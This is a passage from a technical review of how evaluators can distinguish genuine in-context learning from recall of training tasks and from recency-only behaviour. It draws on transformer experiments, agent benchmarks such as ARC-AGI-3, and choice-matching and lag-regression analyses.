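Two further checks support the claim that the model had stopped relying on stored tasks. In the first, the researchers tested it on tasks partway between two training tasks. A model trained on 32 tasks did as badly at the midpoint as the memorising predictor. With 1,024 tasks it did better than that predictor but worse than ridge regression, and with 32,768 it matched ridge regression. The second check addressed another possible explanation, that the model stores every task but blurs them together for lack of precision. Even with the best possible amount of blur, a memorising predictor did worse on new tasks than the model.

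The intermediate result at 1,024 tasks shows that a model can beat pure memorisation on new tasks and still do worse than its context would allow. In an evaluation, a score above the memorising baseline is therefore not enough evidence that the model generalises fully.

The threshold also depended on the problem's dimension, roughly doubling each time the dimension doubled, from about 16,000 tasks in 8 dimensions to about 65,000 in 32. Lu, Letey and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, derived a similar transition mathematically for a simplified transformer. In their analysis, too, the number of training tasks grows in proportion to the dimension, while the number of training sequences grows with its square. They score the model separately on training tasks and new tasks. High accuracy on the training tasks and low accuracy on the new ones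 indicates memorisation, which a single average over both would hide.

### Why memorisation can come later

A model that solves new tasks at one point in training may lose the ability later. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, studied this in transformers trained on linear regression, on estimating the mix of coloured balls in an urn from a series of draws, and on sorting items into two classes. For each setting, the researchers wrote down a memorising and a generalising predictor and measured which one the transformer's outputs resembled more. At intermediate numbers of training tasks, the outputs were closer to the generalising predictor early in training, then moved to the memorising one with further training.

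Their explanation is a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. The memorising predictor fits the training data better, but it has to contain every training task, so it is the more complex of the two. The generalising predictor is simpler, and networks tend to learn simple solutions first. The paper expresses the balance as the log-odds of memorising over generalising after $N$ training steps on $D$ tasks:

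$$\eta(N, D) = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\, \Delta L(D) - \Delta K(D)^{\beta}.$$

The first term is the accumulated evidence for memorising. It contains $\Delta L$, the average advantage of the memorising predictor on the training tasks, and it grows with training, but at a slowing rate. The second term is a fixed penalty for the extra complexity. The researchers estimated complexity from how far ordinary compression software could shrink each predictor's code and data. They fitted the constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to the trained models' outputs.

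When $\eta$ is negative the model mostly generalises, and when it is positive the model mostly memorises. Setting $\eta = 0$ gives the moment of the switch:

$$N^* = \left[\frac{\Delta K(D)^{\beta}}{\gamma\, \Delta L(D)}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

More tasks raise the complexity penalty, so the switch comes later. Because the exponent is greater than 1, the delay grows more than proportionally with the quantity in brackets. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, doubling that quantity would make the switch come four times as late.

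With only three fitted constants, the formula accounted for an average of 97% of the variation in the models' outputs in linear regression, and it did similarly well in the other two settings. But a good fit does not prove that training weighs evidence against complexity in this way. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that a program's compressed size is only a rough proxy for how hard it is for a transformer to implement.

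Wurgaft and colleagues also got a different result from Raventós and colleagues for large numbers of tasks. Raventós and colleagues quadrupled the training of their small model and found that, above the threshold, its predictions kept moving towards those of ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues found that their urn model kept drifting slowly towards memorisation even with many tasks. The results do not directly contradict each other because they come from different problems. The formula of Wurgaft and colleagues also allows for the model never switching to memorisation, if there are so many tasks that the two predictors give almost the same answers.

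The result of a test on new tasks applies only to the version of the model that was tested, because a later version may score higher on the training tasks but lower on new ones.

Larger networks were more prone to memorise in these experiments. Wurgaft and colleagues found that wider networks memorised at higher numbers of tasks than narrower ones did. In the regression experiments, adding layers or width to the small model also raised the number of tasks it needed before it generalised.

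### Four behaviours in one small network

All the evidence so far comes from model outputs, but Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, also looked inside the model. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences of states, with ten possible states. Each sequence was generated from a *transition matrix*, a table that gives the probability of each next state based only on the current one. The number of matrices used in training ranged from 8 to 1,024. The models could use two kinds of information in the context, each either to recall a stored matrix or to predict without one.

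| | From how often each state occurs | From which state follows which |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Memorising | Identify the training matrix by its typical frequencies, then recall it | Identify the training matrix by its typical pairs of states, then recall it |
| Generalising | Predict each state in proportion to its frequency so far | Predict what has followed the current state so far |

Suppose the current state has occurred 20 times before and state B followed it 9 times. The generalising predictor that uses pairs gives B a probability of $(9+1)/(20+10) = 1/3$, where the added 1 and 10 allow for the shortness of the sequence. The memorising predictor infers which training matrix probably produced the sequence and gives B the probability listed there. It would do this even if B had never followed the current state in this context.

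Gibson and colleagues compared the model's predictions with those of all four ideal predictors, on sequences from both old and new matrices. For nearly every combination of number of tasks and training time, the model closely matched one of the four. They then measured the model's *attention*, the weights with which each layer draws information from earlier positions in the sequence. When the model generalised from pairs, the first layer attended to the previous state and the second attended to the positions just after earlier occurrences of the current state. Researchers first identified this arrangement, called an *induction head*, in large language models. When the model memorised from pairs, the first layer again attended to the previous state, but the second spread its attention across the whole sequence and averaged the information into a summary.

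To test what the summary does, the researchers took the summary that the model had formed from one matrix's sequence and inserted it while the model was reading a sequence from another matrix. The model then predicted according to the first matrix. This is stronger evidence of recall than a score, because the researchers changed the identity of the task inside the model and its predictions changed to match.

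Spread-out attention does not prove memorisation, however. Gibson and colleagues showed that in a simplified version of the same circuit, the summary can carry the transition statistics themselves if it has enough capacity and training includes enough different transition matrices. The circuit then generalises without an induction head. An evaluator who finds such a circuit in another model would still need to compare the model's outputs on training tasks and new ones.

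The experiments also help explain why studies disagree about thresholds, since Gibson and colleagues found two. Below about 94 matrices, the network memorised before a generalising circuit could form. Above that number, the generalising circuit formed first, but memorisation could still replace it after long training. They estimate that from about 7,000 matrices upwards, the network cannot store enough of them for memorisation to replace the generalising circuit. The 7,000 figure is an extrapolation, and a different method gave about 5,000.

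The first threshold depends on how quickly the network learns the generalising circuit compared with the memorising one. The researchers trained 64 networks with 94 matrices, varying only the random starting weights. Some networks formed the generalising circuit early, while others had not formed it by the end of training. Slowing the learning of the generalising circuit roughly doubled the threshold, and giving the network the identity of each task, which made memorising easier, raised it about tenfold. So even complete knowledge of the number and type of training tasks is not always enough to predict which strategy a model will learn.

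Memorising can also mislead an evaluator because it can produce good predictions sooner than generalising. In a comparison with 128 matrices, the ideal memorising predictor that used pairs was close to its best after about 100 states, while the generalising predictor needed about 10,000 to become comparable. If a model predicts better on average than the ideal generalising predictor on a familiar task, it must be using knowledge of the training tasks. The fastest adaptation in a test may therefore be the clearest sign that the model has recognised a task from training.

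### Randomised decision processes

The models in these experiments only make predictions, whereas an agent's choices also determine what evidence it receives. *Towards Large-Scale In-Context Reinforcement Learning by Meta-Training in Randomized Worlds* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) studies the question in a setting closer to an agent's, using AnyMDP, a generator of random decision problems. Each problem has numbered states, actions, a table of probabilities for where each action leads, and a table of rewards. A problem with only one state is a bandit problem. In larger problems, the generator makes the most valuable states exponentially harder to reach by random actions.

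The OmniRL model trained only on these problems, with contexts of up to 512,000 steps. It learned by imitation, predicting the optimal policy's action at every step. The recorded actions came from seven kinds of policy, from short-sighted to optimal, so the model saw many kinds of mistakes in its context, but its training target never taught it to copy them.

Wang and colleagues report that the model needed at least 10,000 different problems before it learned new ones from context. With fewer, it relied on what they call *task recognition*. Judging by the description on the project's web page, FutureAGI's *OmniRL*, this is the same as task memorisation. They add that most earlier work on in-context reinforcement learning used fewer than 1,000 distinct tasks. If a threshold of 10,000 were typical, many earlier agents would have been recognising tasks, but the thresholds in the other experiments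 vary too much to assume that.

To solve new problems, the model needed more varied training and took longer to adapt, so Wang and colleagues recommend judging such agents by the level they eventually reach rather than by their first few attempts. The comparison between the two ideal predictors suggests why adaptation takes longer, since an agent can recognise a known problem from a few clues but has to learn an unknown one piece by piece. When the test resembles the training, a recovery-time measure based only on speed would therefore favour an agent that recognises problems over one that learns them. OmniRL's problems also cover a narrower range than their number suggests. *ICR-RL* (2025), which proposes a rival method, points out that OmniRL handles only discrete environments and depends on massive training on this type of problem.

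Task variety also helped in a richer environment. Google DeepMind's Adaptive Agent learned from a large pool of simulated games. According to the review *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a larger pool always improved the agent's median performance, especially when it had only a few attempts. Increasing the model size or context length brought steady gains as attempts accumulated, but only if the pool was large enough. This is compatible with the finding about slow adaptation, because more variety can speed up learning on new tasks while recognising an old task remains faster.

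Researchers also need to say how the new tasks differ from the old ones. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data* (2026) uses a common test called Dark Room, in which an agent searches a 10-by-10 grid for a hidden goal. The agent trains on 80 of the 100 possible goal squares and is tested on the other 20. The room and the effects of each move stay the same. An agent that sweeps every square in a fixed order would therefore find all 20 test goals without inferring anything. Only a direct return to the goal on later attempts would show that the agent had used its experience.

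*METTA* (2026) uses a more demanding split. It trains an agent on some families of tasks for a simulated robot arm and tests it on others, where its success rate exceeds that of rival methods by up to about 40%. These scores are good evidence of generalisation beyond memorisation. *METTA* also presents as evidence a plot of the agent's internal summaries of its context, in which new tasks appear close to related training tasks. The plot is not good evidence, because an agent that only recognised training tasks would also place a new task beside its nearest relative in training, and Gibson and colleagues found neat clusters of tasks in a network that was memorising.

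### What carries over to large language models

Nobody can write down the memorising predictor for a large language model, because its formula requires a list of training tasks and web text does not come divided into tasks. Raventós and colleagues say it is unclear how to sort such text into tasks or measure their diversity. The thresholds do not transfer to language models either. They range from about 94 transition matrices to tens of thousands of regression tasks, and they shift with the network, the problem and the course of training. Language models also have far more capacity than these small networks, which favours memorising, and far more varied training data, which favours generalising. The small experiments cannot show which effect is stronger.

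Training a language model further on a known list of tasks lets researchers rule out recall of the test tasks from that stage, but not from the original training. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) trains a model on games such as Minesweeper and Blackjack, then tests it on different ones, such as Mastermind and mazes. The paper argues that the games differ too much for a fixed strategy to carry over, so the model has to work out each new game from its interactions. But the original training text very probably contained explanations of Mastermind, so the model could have recalled a strategy for the game, although it would still need the feedback to find the secret code.

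The internal evidence applies only partly to large language models. Gibson and colleagues note that researchers have proposed both induction heads and compact task summaries to explain how these models learn from context. Their small transformer shows what a complete circuit based on task summaries could look like, but researchers had not yet found one in a large model. Someone with access to a model's weights could look for such a circuit and repeat the summary-swapping experiment, but this is impossible with a model available only through an interface.

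In all of the prediction experiments, the rules that produce the examples stay the same throughout a context, so old examples never become stale. Ridge regression gives the first example as much weight as the last, so if the hidden vector changed halfway through, its estimate would blend the old and new vectors. Matching ridge regression therefore shows that a model can learn a new task from a context containing only that task, but not that it can detect a change of task.

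The test at the midpoint between two training tasks is the easiest part to reuse, because it requires knowing only a few of the tasks the model has learned, not the whole list. At the support desk, an evaluator could design an update in which one command keeps its original meaning and another keeps its meaning from the first update, but the full set of meanings matches neither. An agent that recalls complete sets of meanings would get some tickets wrong however many results it saw. An agent that passed could still be choosing each command from its latest rewards, if the order of the tickets allowed it.

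## Tests in environments the agent cannot have seen

An evaluator who has no list of a language model's training tasks can still test for recall by giving the agent an environment that its training data cannot have contained, where memorised answers should not help. But every new environment has something in common with old ones, and what the test shows depends on how much they share.

### What an agent can still recall

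A generator's *seed* is a number that fixes its random choices, so a new seed produces a new task with the same rules. A new template changes the pattern of the task, and a new generator changes the whole family of tasks. Evaluators can also rename the objects or permute the actions in a familiar environment. The four kinds of novelty might look like this at the support desk.

| What is new | Example | What the agent could still recall |
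| --- | --- | --- |
| Seed | Other customers and tickets, after the same swap of `close` and `hold` | The swap and how to deal with it |
| Template | Each ticket now needs two commands in the right order | What each command does |
| Generator | A greenhouse controller with rules that somebody has just invented | General habits, such as trying each control once |
| Names or actions | The same desk, with commands called `k1`, `k2` and `k3` | How a support desk works, once the agent knows which command is which |

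The first three rows leave the agent progressively less to recall. Renaming instead removes the names that would trigger recall but leaves the environment's structure intact. Permuting the actions, as the support desk's first update did, is a harsher test, because an agent that relies on its old knowledge chooses the wrong command.

An evaluator who writes a new task generator can keep its tasks out of the agent's memory store but cannot search a pretrained model's training data for them. The claim that the generator is held out therefore depends on when the evaluator wrote it and who has had access to it since.

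### New seeds and new templates

An agent that improves over repeated attempts at one task may only be refining a sequence of actions that works there. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of this improvement remains when the seed changes. It has 20 text games with hidden rules. In one, Poisoner, the player serves dishes to a king and has to infer his tastes from what he accepts. Ten of the games, including Poisoner, change the menus, guests or characters in every episode but keep the underlying rule. As a control, the researchers also ran those ten with the same instance in every episode.

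All the models ran in the same *harness*, the software that connects a model to its environment and controls what stays in its context. The *learning slope* below is the average change in score per episode over ten episodes, on a scale where 100 is roughly the best possible score.

| Model | Same instance every time | New instance every time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.90 | 2.23 |
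| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.50 | 2.76 |
| Kimi K3 | 4.19 | 3.31 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.10 | 3.51 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.72 | 1.78 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 3.16 | 3.57 |

Claude Sonnet 5 improved faster than any other model in this harness when the instance stayed the same, but it was among the slowest when the instance changed, so much of what it learned was evidently specific to one instance. In the logs of a game about pleasing a series of bosses, Opus 5 applied a rule it had learned from earlier bosses to a new one, whereas Sonnet 5 tested the new boss's preferences from scratch. In three episodes of Poisoner, GPT-5 Mini served the first dish on the menu at every banquet, although the king had both accepted and rejected dishes in that position. With only three runs per game, small differences between the slopes mean little, and Qwen's figures cover nine games rather than ten.

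A new seed rules out replay of a stored sequence, but an agent that already knew the rule would still pass. A new template tests for that, and evaluators can get evidence about templates by reporting their scores separately. Lee, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) did this in *Learning What vs. Learning How* because they suspected that some of their training examples had leaked solutions to the test tasks. They were fine-tuning a small model, Qwen3-4B, to work with simulated patient records. The suspect examples were *rehearsals* in the harness used for the test, in which the instructions gave the solution and the model only had to carry it out. Other examples showed solved tasks in other harnesses. Either kind alone helped little, but the combination helped a great deal.

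The test used ten templates, and the rehearsals came from only four of them. Adding rehearsal improved success rates on all six of the others, by between 13.9 and 44.4 percentage points, and raised their average from 8.5% to 42.2%. Pooled over tasks, the gain was 34.0 points on the never-rehearsed templates and 36.6 on the rehearsed ones. If leakage explained the gain, the never-rehearsed templates should have improved little.

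This rules out the explanation that rehearsal worked only by teaching the model the answers to rehearsed templates, though it may still have given some template-specific help. Two rehearsed templates that only required looking something up gained 80.5 and 58.2 points, while the three comparable templates without rehearsal gained 22.6 to 42.2. Lee and colleagues point out that the two rehearsed templates were also among the easiest.

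The result is less like in-context adaptation than it may look, because the researchers changed the model's weights and split the tasks so that every template appeared in both the training and test sets. The six templates were new to the rehearsals, but the model could have learned them from the solved tasks.

### New generators

Li and colleagues invented rules that contradict what a model would expect. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted and working hard does not. They cannot prove that the training data contains no similar rule, but they ran models with and without a record of earlier episodes. Comparing the two gives a better idea of how much the models already knew.

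Without the record, Kimi K3 averaged 31.9 and improved by 0.3 points between the first and last episodes. With it, the model averaged 48.0 and improved by 16.9. The models therefore had considerable ability without experience of earlier episodes, so a raw score in a new game is a poor measure of learning. Some of the 31.9 may also reflect learning within an episode, since the model still saw the current one. The improvement is more informative because prior knowledge was the same in both conditions. For Claude Opus 5 on just the ten games with changing instances, the researchers also reported slopes of 2.88 with the record and −0.41 without it. Recall from training and replay of an old sequence don't explain that difference well, but following recent rewards could explain part of it.

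ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, is the best-known attempt to test agents on new generators. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nobody explains the controls or the goal. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the designers avoided letters, numbers and recognisable objects, and kept the games' informal names private because a name might give away the goal.

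The designers also had a practical test for whether two games were different, which was to ask if one program could solve both and be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If the separate solutions were 400 lines each, a joint solution of 400 lines or fewer would mean the games were probably too similar. This is a reasonable way to tell a new generator from a new template, but it compares the games only with one another, not with what a model saw in training.

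Private games are not necessarily new to a model. According to *Schema* (2026), the benchmark has 25 public games, 55 semi-private games that ARC Prize runs itself, and 55 private games for a competition. A developer could generate thousands of games similar to the public ones and train a model on them. If the hidden games came from the same distribution, the model would need little adaptation, for the same reason that small transformers coped with new tasks after training on enough varied ones.

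The designers believe something like this happened with their earlier benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. When they tested Gemini 3 Deep Think on puzzles written as grids of numbers, the model referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. The benchmark uses those colours for those numbers, but the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor the benchmark. The designers concluded that hidden tasks need to differ in kind from public ones. ARC Prize (2026) reports that one competitor found results on the public ARC-AGI-3 games were not a reliable guide to the hidden leaderboard. This is a small sign that the hidden games do differ, though overfitting to the public games could produce the same mismatch.

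The competition runs in a sandbox without network access (*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, 2026), so models available only through their companies' servers cannot enter. These models' official scores come from the semi-private games.

### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 scores an agent by how many actions it needs compared with people playing for the first time. An agent that uses twice as many actions on a level as the human baseline gets a quarter of the credit. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, frontier models scored below 1%. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gave official scores of 0.4% for GPT-5.5 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% the same month. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

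Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% on the same games with the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes a model writes down. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own context management, which preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long histories.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
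| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra's weights were the same in both columns, so anything it had memorised in training was available in both. An agent that recalled finished solutions would have had little need for its earlier reasoning, and neither would a recency-only agent. The gap is therefore evidence that Astra depends on information it accumulated earlier in the game, and that much of its failure in the Standard harness came from losing that information.

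OpenAI had already found a similar effect in GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

But the gap does not measure how well Astra infers rules. The preserved reasoning could contain a rule the model had worked out, half a plan, or just a list of where things were on the screen. OpenAI also trains its models with retained reasoning, so the Standard harness both removes some of Astra's memory and makes it work in an unfamiliar way. The unfamiliarity may matter, because in experiments by Lee and colleagues, training a model on one harness sometimes ruined its performance on another, even though it had learned the tasks. An evaluator could separate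 the effect of lost memory from that of unfamiliarity by keeping the Provider Adapter but deleting particular parts of the retained context.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises the widespread comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which does not measure progress between models because the scores came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, which produced Sol's score, Astra scored 62.7%. The developers of another harness, Strands Agents, claim 99.95% for Claude Opus 5, far above its official score. This self-reported result needs an independent test on hidden games, because a harness can contain its designers' knowledge of the games.

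Astra's efficiency is also hard to interpret. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, it beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used about half as many actions on average. This could be very good inference, or recognition if Astra trained on many similar games. Some of its notes contain details clearly specific to the game at hand, such as the screen coordinates of a control that rotates an object. Astra must have obtained those details from its context, even if it already knew the kind of puzzle.

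### Familiar tasks with changed names or tools

If evaluators disguise the names in a familiar environment, they can compare results directly with the original, which they can't do with an entirely new environment. *AgentLongBench* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this comparison to estimate how much models rely on knowledge from training. The benchmark consists of logs from a guessing game about a hidden item. After each wrong guess, the log states which of the guessed item's attributes match the target and whether its numbers are too high or too low. In one version the items are Pokémon. In the *knowledge-free* version, every name and attribute is a code, such as `Item_84` for an item or `A1V1` for an attribute's value.

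The hardest task is to name the hidden item by combining all the clues in the log. With shorter logs, GPT-4.1 succeeded about 30–40% of the time in the Pokémon version. In the coded version, the success rates of nearly all models fell to almost zero. Fang and colleagues conclude that the models had partly relied on remembered links between Pokémon and their attributes instead of logical reasoning.

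That is plausible, but the codes may also be harder to read, since `A1V1` is easier to confuse with `A1V2` than fire is with water. Invented but distinctive names would keep models from using prior knowledge without adding this difficulty. Another control could keep the real Pokémon names but shuffle their attributes. A model that reads the log should do as well as before, while one that relies on memory should make predictable mistakes. The tests also used models from 2025 or earlier and only asked them questions about program-generated logs, so the models never had to choose the most informative guess.

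In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested agents that carry out tasks by typing commands in a terminal. They had GPT-5.5 solve a task and then identify an assumption behind its solution, such as permission to write to a particular directory. They then changed the environment so that the assumption no longer held, without changing the instructions or grading. They kept an altered task only if the old solution failed, a revised one worked, and GPT-5.5 could solve it at least once.

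Seven models then tried the original and altered tasks from three collections, five times each.

| Collection | Task pairs | Original | Altered | Gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Endless Terminals | 140 | 84.1% | 53.4% | 30.7 |
| TB-Lite | 118 | 63.6% | 37.6% | 26.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 87 | 56.2% | 39.8% | 16.5 |

Success on the original tasks did not reliably predict success on the altered ones. In the first collection, GPT-5.4-mini did slightly better than Kimi-2.6 on the original tasks (94.5% against 92.7%) but much worse on the altered ones (61.9% against 74.7%). The agents succeeded by avoiding the change in at most 2.7% of attempts.

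A standard procedure from training would fail on these altered tasks, but a standard repair might work, because the web has plenty of advice on problems such as read-only directories. Singh and colleagues also rated how likely each change was to occur in real deployments and used the ratings to select their test tasks. This makes the results more relevant to practice, but people have also written about the changes that happen often.

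Their training experiments show how a test like this can lose its value. After reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks, the small model Qwen3-8B reached a success rate of only 11.1% on altered tasks. When they replaced half of the training tasks with altered ones, it reached 27.6%, with almost no loss on the originals. In the second collection, which drew on different original tasks, success rose only from 2.7% to 4.1%. The test tasks differed from the training tasks, but the same pipeline had altered them all. The model may have learned to diagnose unexpected failures in general, or it may have learned the kinds of change that this pipeline tends to produce. Altered environments from another source could distinguish the two.

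### Novelty or difficulty?

A model may do worse in a new environment because the problem is harder, not because it is less familiar. In ARC-AGI-3, for example, the designers wanted reasoning to be the main challenge, but *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that perception, not planning, determines the scores. A model that has trouble turning a grid of numbers into objects will fail in a new game even if it could easily infer the rules.

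An evaluator could match the difficulty of the old and new environments using measures that do not depend on a model's knowledge, such as the length of the shortest solution or the number of results an ideal player needs to identify the rule. The control by Li and colleagues matches difficulty unusually well because both conditions use the same games and rules. The matching is looser in the terminal study, where an altered task has the same goal as the original but may take more steps. Singh and colleagues also selected their test tasks partly by how much the change affected a weak model, so the average gap depends on their selection as well as on the agents.

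Human baselines help because people are new to all the invented games. If people find two games equally hard and a model does much worse on one, that game is probably less familiar to the model or needs a skill that the model lacks. However, the comparison depends heavily on which people are used. Li and colleagues had 21 to 30 students play each game. The top student scores averaged 84.3 across the games, above Claude Opus 5.5's 80.1, but the average over all students was 43.6. Comparing the best of more than 20 people with a model's average over three runs also favours the people. ARC Prize reports that humans can solve 100% of its games, which shows that the games are solvable, but OpenAI estimated from the gameplay logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public set.

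The most direct control is to give the same model the rules. Singh and colleagues did this by adding a description of the change to the instructions, without advice on how to respond. If $P_{\text{base}}$, $P_{\text{novel}}$ and $P_{\text{disc}}$ are the success rates on the original task, the altered task and the altered task with the change disclosed, the gap splits into two parts:

$$P_{\text{base}} - P_{\text{novel}} = (P_{\text{base}} - P_{\text{disc}}) + (P_{\text{disc}} - P_{\text{novel}}).$$

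Part of the gap is the loss that remains when the agent knows about the change, and the rest is the loss from having to discover it. In the Endless Terminals tasks, telling the agent about the change recovered 71.7% of the gap on average, and between 59.2% and 82.1% depending on the model. So most of the loss came from not knowing about the change in advance, and a little over a quarter came from the altered task being harder to complete.

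To find out what has changed, an agent must do more than notice that something is wrong. An automated judge based on GPT-5.5 found that GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 each recognised the change in about 80% of attempts. GPT-5.5 went on to revise its strategy in 77.5% of attempts, but Grok-4.20 did so in only 47.1%. Telling an agent about the change also saves it the time it would have spent on its original plan, so the 71.7% does not purely measure failure to infer the change.

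The same control can separate novelty from difficulty when the whole generator is new. The evaluator runs the model on a familiar and a new game, with the rules hidden and with the rules supplied. These are invented scores:

| | Rules supplied | Rules hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar game | 90 | 88 |
| New game | 70 | 45 |

When the rules are hidden, the model scores 43 points lower in the new game than in the familiar one. It scores 20 points lower even when it is given the rules, so at most 23 points come from having to discover them. The other 20 may arise because the new game is harder for everyone, because the model has had no practice at it, or both. Human scores on the two games would help separate these explanations.

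Supplying the rules would also help explain some of the failures that Li and colleagues describe. In their game Haunted Inn, the player must assign guests to rooms without breaking hidden taboos. In one run, Claude Opus 5 wrote down the relevant taboos correctly but filled the rooms without planning ahead, which left no safe room for the last guest. If an agent makes this mistake even when its instructions list the taboos, it has a planning problem, and a low score in the ordinary version of the game would be weak evidence about its ability to adapt.

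## Choice-by-choice tests for recency-only behaviour

Unfamiliar environments make recall less likely, but they do not rule out recency-only behaviour. To detect it, an evaluator can look at individual choices where the latest reward favours one action and the whole history favours another. The action the agent picks is evidence about which it uses.

### Comparing choices with three rules

In *choice matching*, the evaluator writes down several simple rules, gives each rule the history the agent had before each choice, and counts how often the rule makes the same choice as the agent. In the following invented example, an agent chooses between A and B for seven rounds and sees both options' payoffs after each round. The *recency rule* picks the option with the higher payoff in the last round. *Win-stay lose-shift* repeats the agent's last choice if its payoff was positive and switches otherwise.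 The *full-history rule* picks the option with the higher average payoff so far.

| Round | Recency | Win-stay lose-shift | Full history | Agent's choice | Payoffs of A and B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | – | – | – | A | 4 and 1 |
| 2 | A | A | A | A | 3 and 5 |
| 3 | B | A | A | B | 2 and 0 |
| 4 | A | A | A | A | 0 and −2 |
| 5 | A | B | A | A | 1 and 4 |
| 6 | B | A | A | B | 0 and 3 |
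| 7 | B | B | B | B | |

From round 2 onwards, the recency rule matches all six choices, the full-history rule four, and win-stay lose-shift three. All three rules agree in rounds 2, 4 and 7, so those choices can't show which rule the agent follows. In the other three rounds, the full-history rule matches only once, so its total of four out of six may overstate the support for it. An evaluator should therefore separately report the rounds where the rules disagree, and choose payoffs that produce many such rounds.

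*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) points out that a rule can also match an agent's choices very well without explaining them. Suppose an agent chooses A for 50 rounds, the payoffs swap, and it chooses B for the next 50. The rule "repeat the last choice" predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first. But if the rule played the game on its own, it would never leave A. So the evaluator should also run each rule alone through the whole task and check whether it reproduces the agent's behaviour around the shift.

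### Regressing choices on earlier rewards

A *lag regression* estimates how much each past round influences a choice, so the evaluator does not have to guess the exact rule first. Let $d_{t-k}$ be A's payoff minus B's payoff $k$ rounds before round $t$, and let $c_{t-1}$ be 1 if the agent's last choice was A and −1 if it was B. The regression fits

$$\ln\frac{P(a_t = \text{A})}{P(a_t = \text{B})} = \beta_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \beta_k\, d_{t-k} + \rho\, c_{t-1}.$$

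The coefficient $\beta_k$ measures the influence of payoffs from $k$ rounds ago, and $\rho$ measures the tendency to repeat a choice whatever it paid. Different kinds of agent should produce different patterns:

| Agent | Expected coefficients |
| --- | --- |
| Uses the last round only | $\beta_1$ large, all later ones near zero |
| Averages a sliding window of $W$ rounds | About equal up to lag $W$, then near zero |
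| Discounts old results | Each $\beta_k$ smaller than the one before by a constant factor |
| Averages the full history | About equal at every lag |
| Repeats itself from habit | All $\beta_k$ near zero, $\rho$ large |

Win-stay lose-shift ignores the option it did not choose, so detecting it requires a further term for the chosen option's own payoff.

The payoffs need to vary independently from round to round. If they change slowly, the last payoff closely resembles the one before it, and the regression cannot separate their effects. Leaving out $\rho$ could also make habit look like long memory, because an agent that tends to repeat its choices may stay for a long time with whichever option rewarded it early on. A large $\beta_1$ does not indicate poor inference when shifts are so frequent that the latest result is the best guide.

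### Models that follow the last result

Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, applied choice matching to GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Each model played four games of 100 rounds with two options, and 110 people each played one of the games. After every round, the player saw both payoffs. The models received their history in one of two ways, either as an ordinary chat or as a numbered record of all past rounds that the researchers repeated in every prompt. Averaged over the four games, the rules matched the following percentages of choices:

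| Player | Recency | Win-stay lose-shift | Full history |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini, repeated record | 84 | 62 | 67 |
| Gemini, chat | 91 | 76 | 57 |
| GPT-4o mini, repeated record | 82 | 71 | 61 |
| GPT-4o mini, chat | 78 | 88 | 51 |
| People | 67 | 50 | 65 |

The models matched the recency rule in 78% to 91% of choices, compared with 67% for people. But these averages combine games that test for recency in very different ways.

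In the first game, one option always paid 0, and the other paid 1 in 90% of rounds and −10 in the rest. People chose the risky option 71% of the time. Someone who chose it that often but ignored the last round would match the recency rule in $0.71 \times 0.9 + 0.29 \times 0.1$ of choices, or about 67%, the same rate as people did. GPT-4o mini with the repeated record chose the risky option 90% of the time and matched the rule in 98% of choices, compared with 82% expected by chance. Correcting for chance makes the contrast between the model and people more convincing than the raw percentages do.

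The second game reversed the signs, so the risky option usually gave −1 and occasionally 10. In this game, the recency rule stays with the safe option until the risky one gives 10, while win-stay lose-shift treats the safe option's 0 as a failure and keeps switching. In the chat format, GPT-4o mini matched win-stay lose-shift in 92% of choices and the recency rule in 56%. With the repeated record, it matched win-stay lose-shift in 44% and the recency rule in 76%. Changing only how the history was presented changed which rule fitted best.

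In the third game, the two options always paid out in the same rounds, and the same option always paid more. Gemini with the repeated record matched the full-history rule in 96% of choices and the recency rule in 75%. An agent that always chose the better option would also match the recency rule 75% of the time if that rule breaks ties at random, because the options tie in half of the rounds. So the 75% match is not evidence that Gemini followed recent results in this game.

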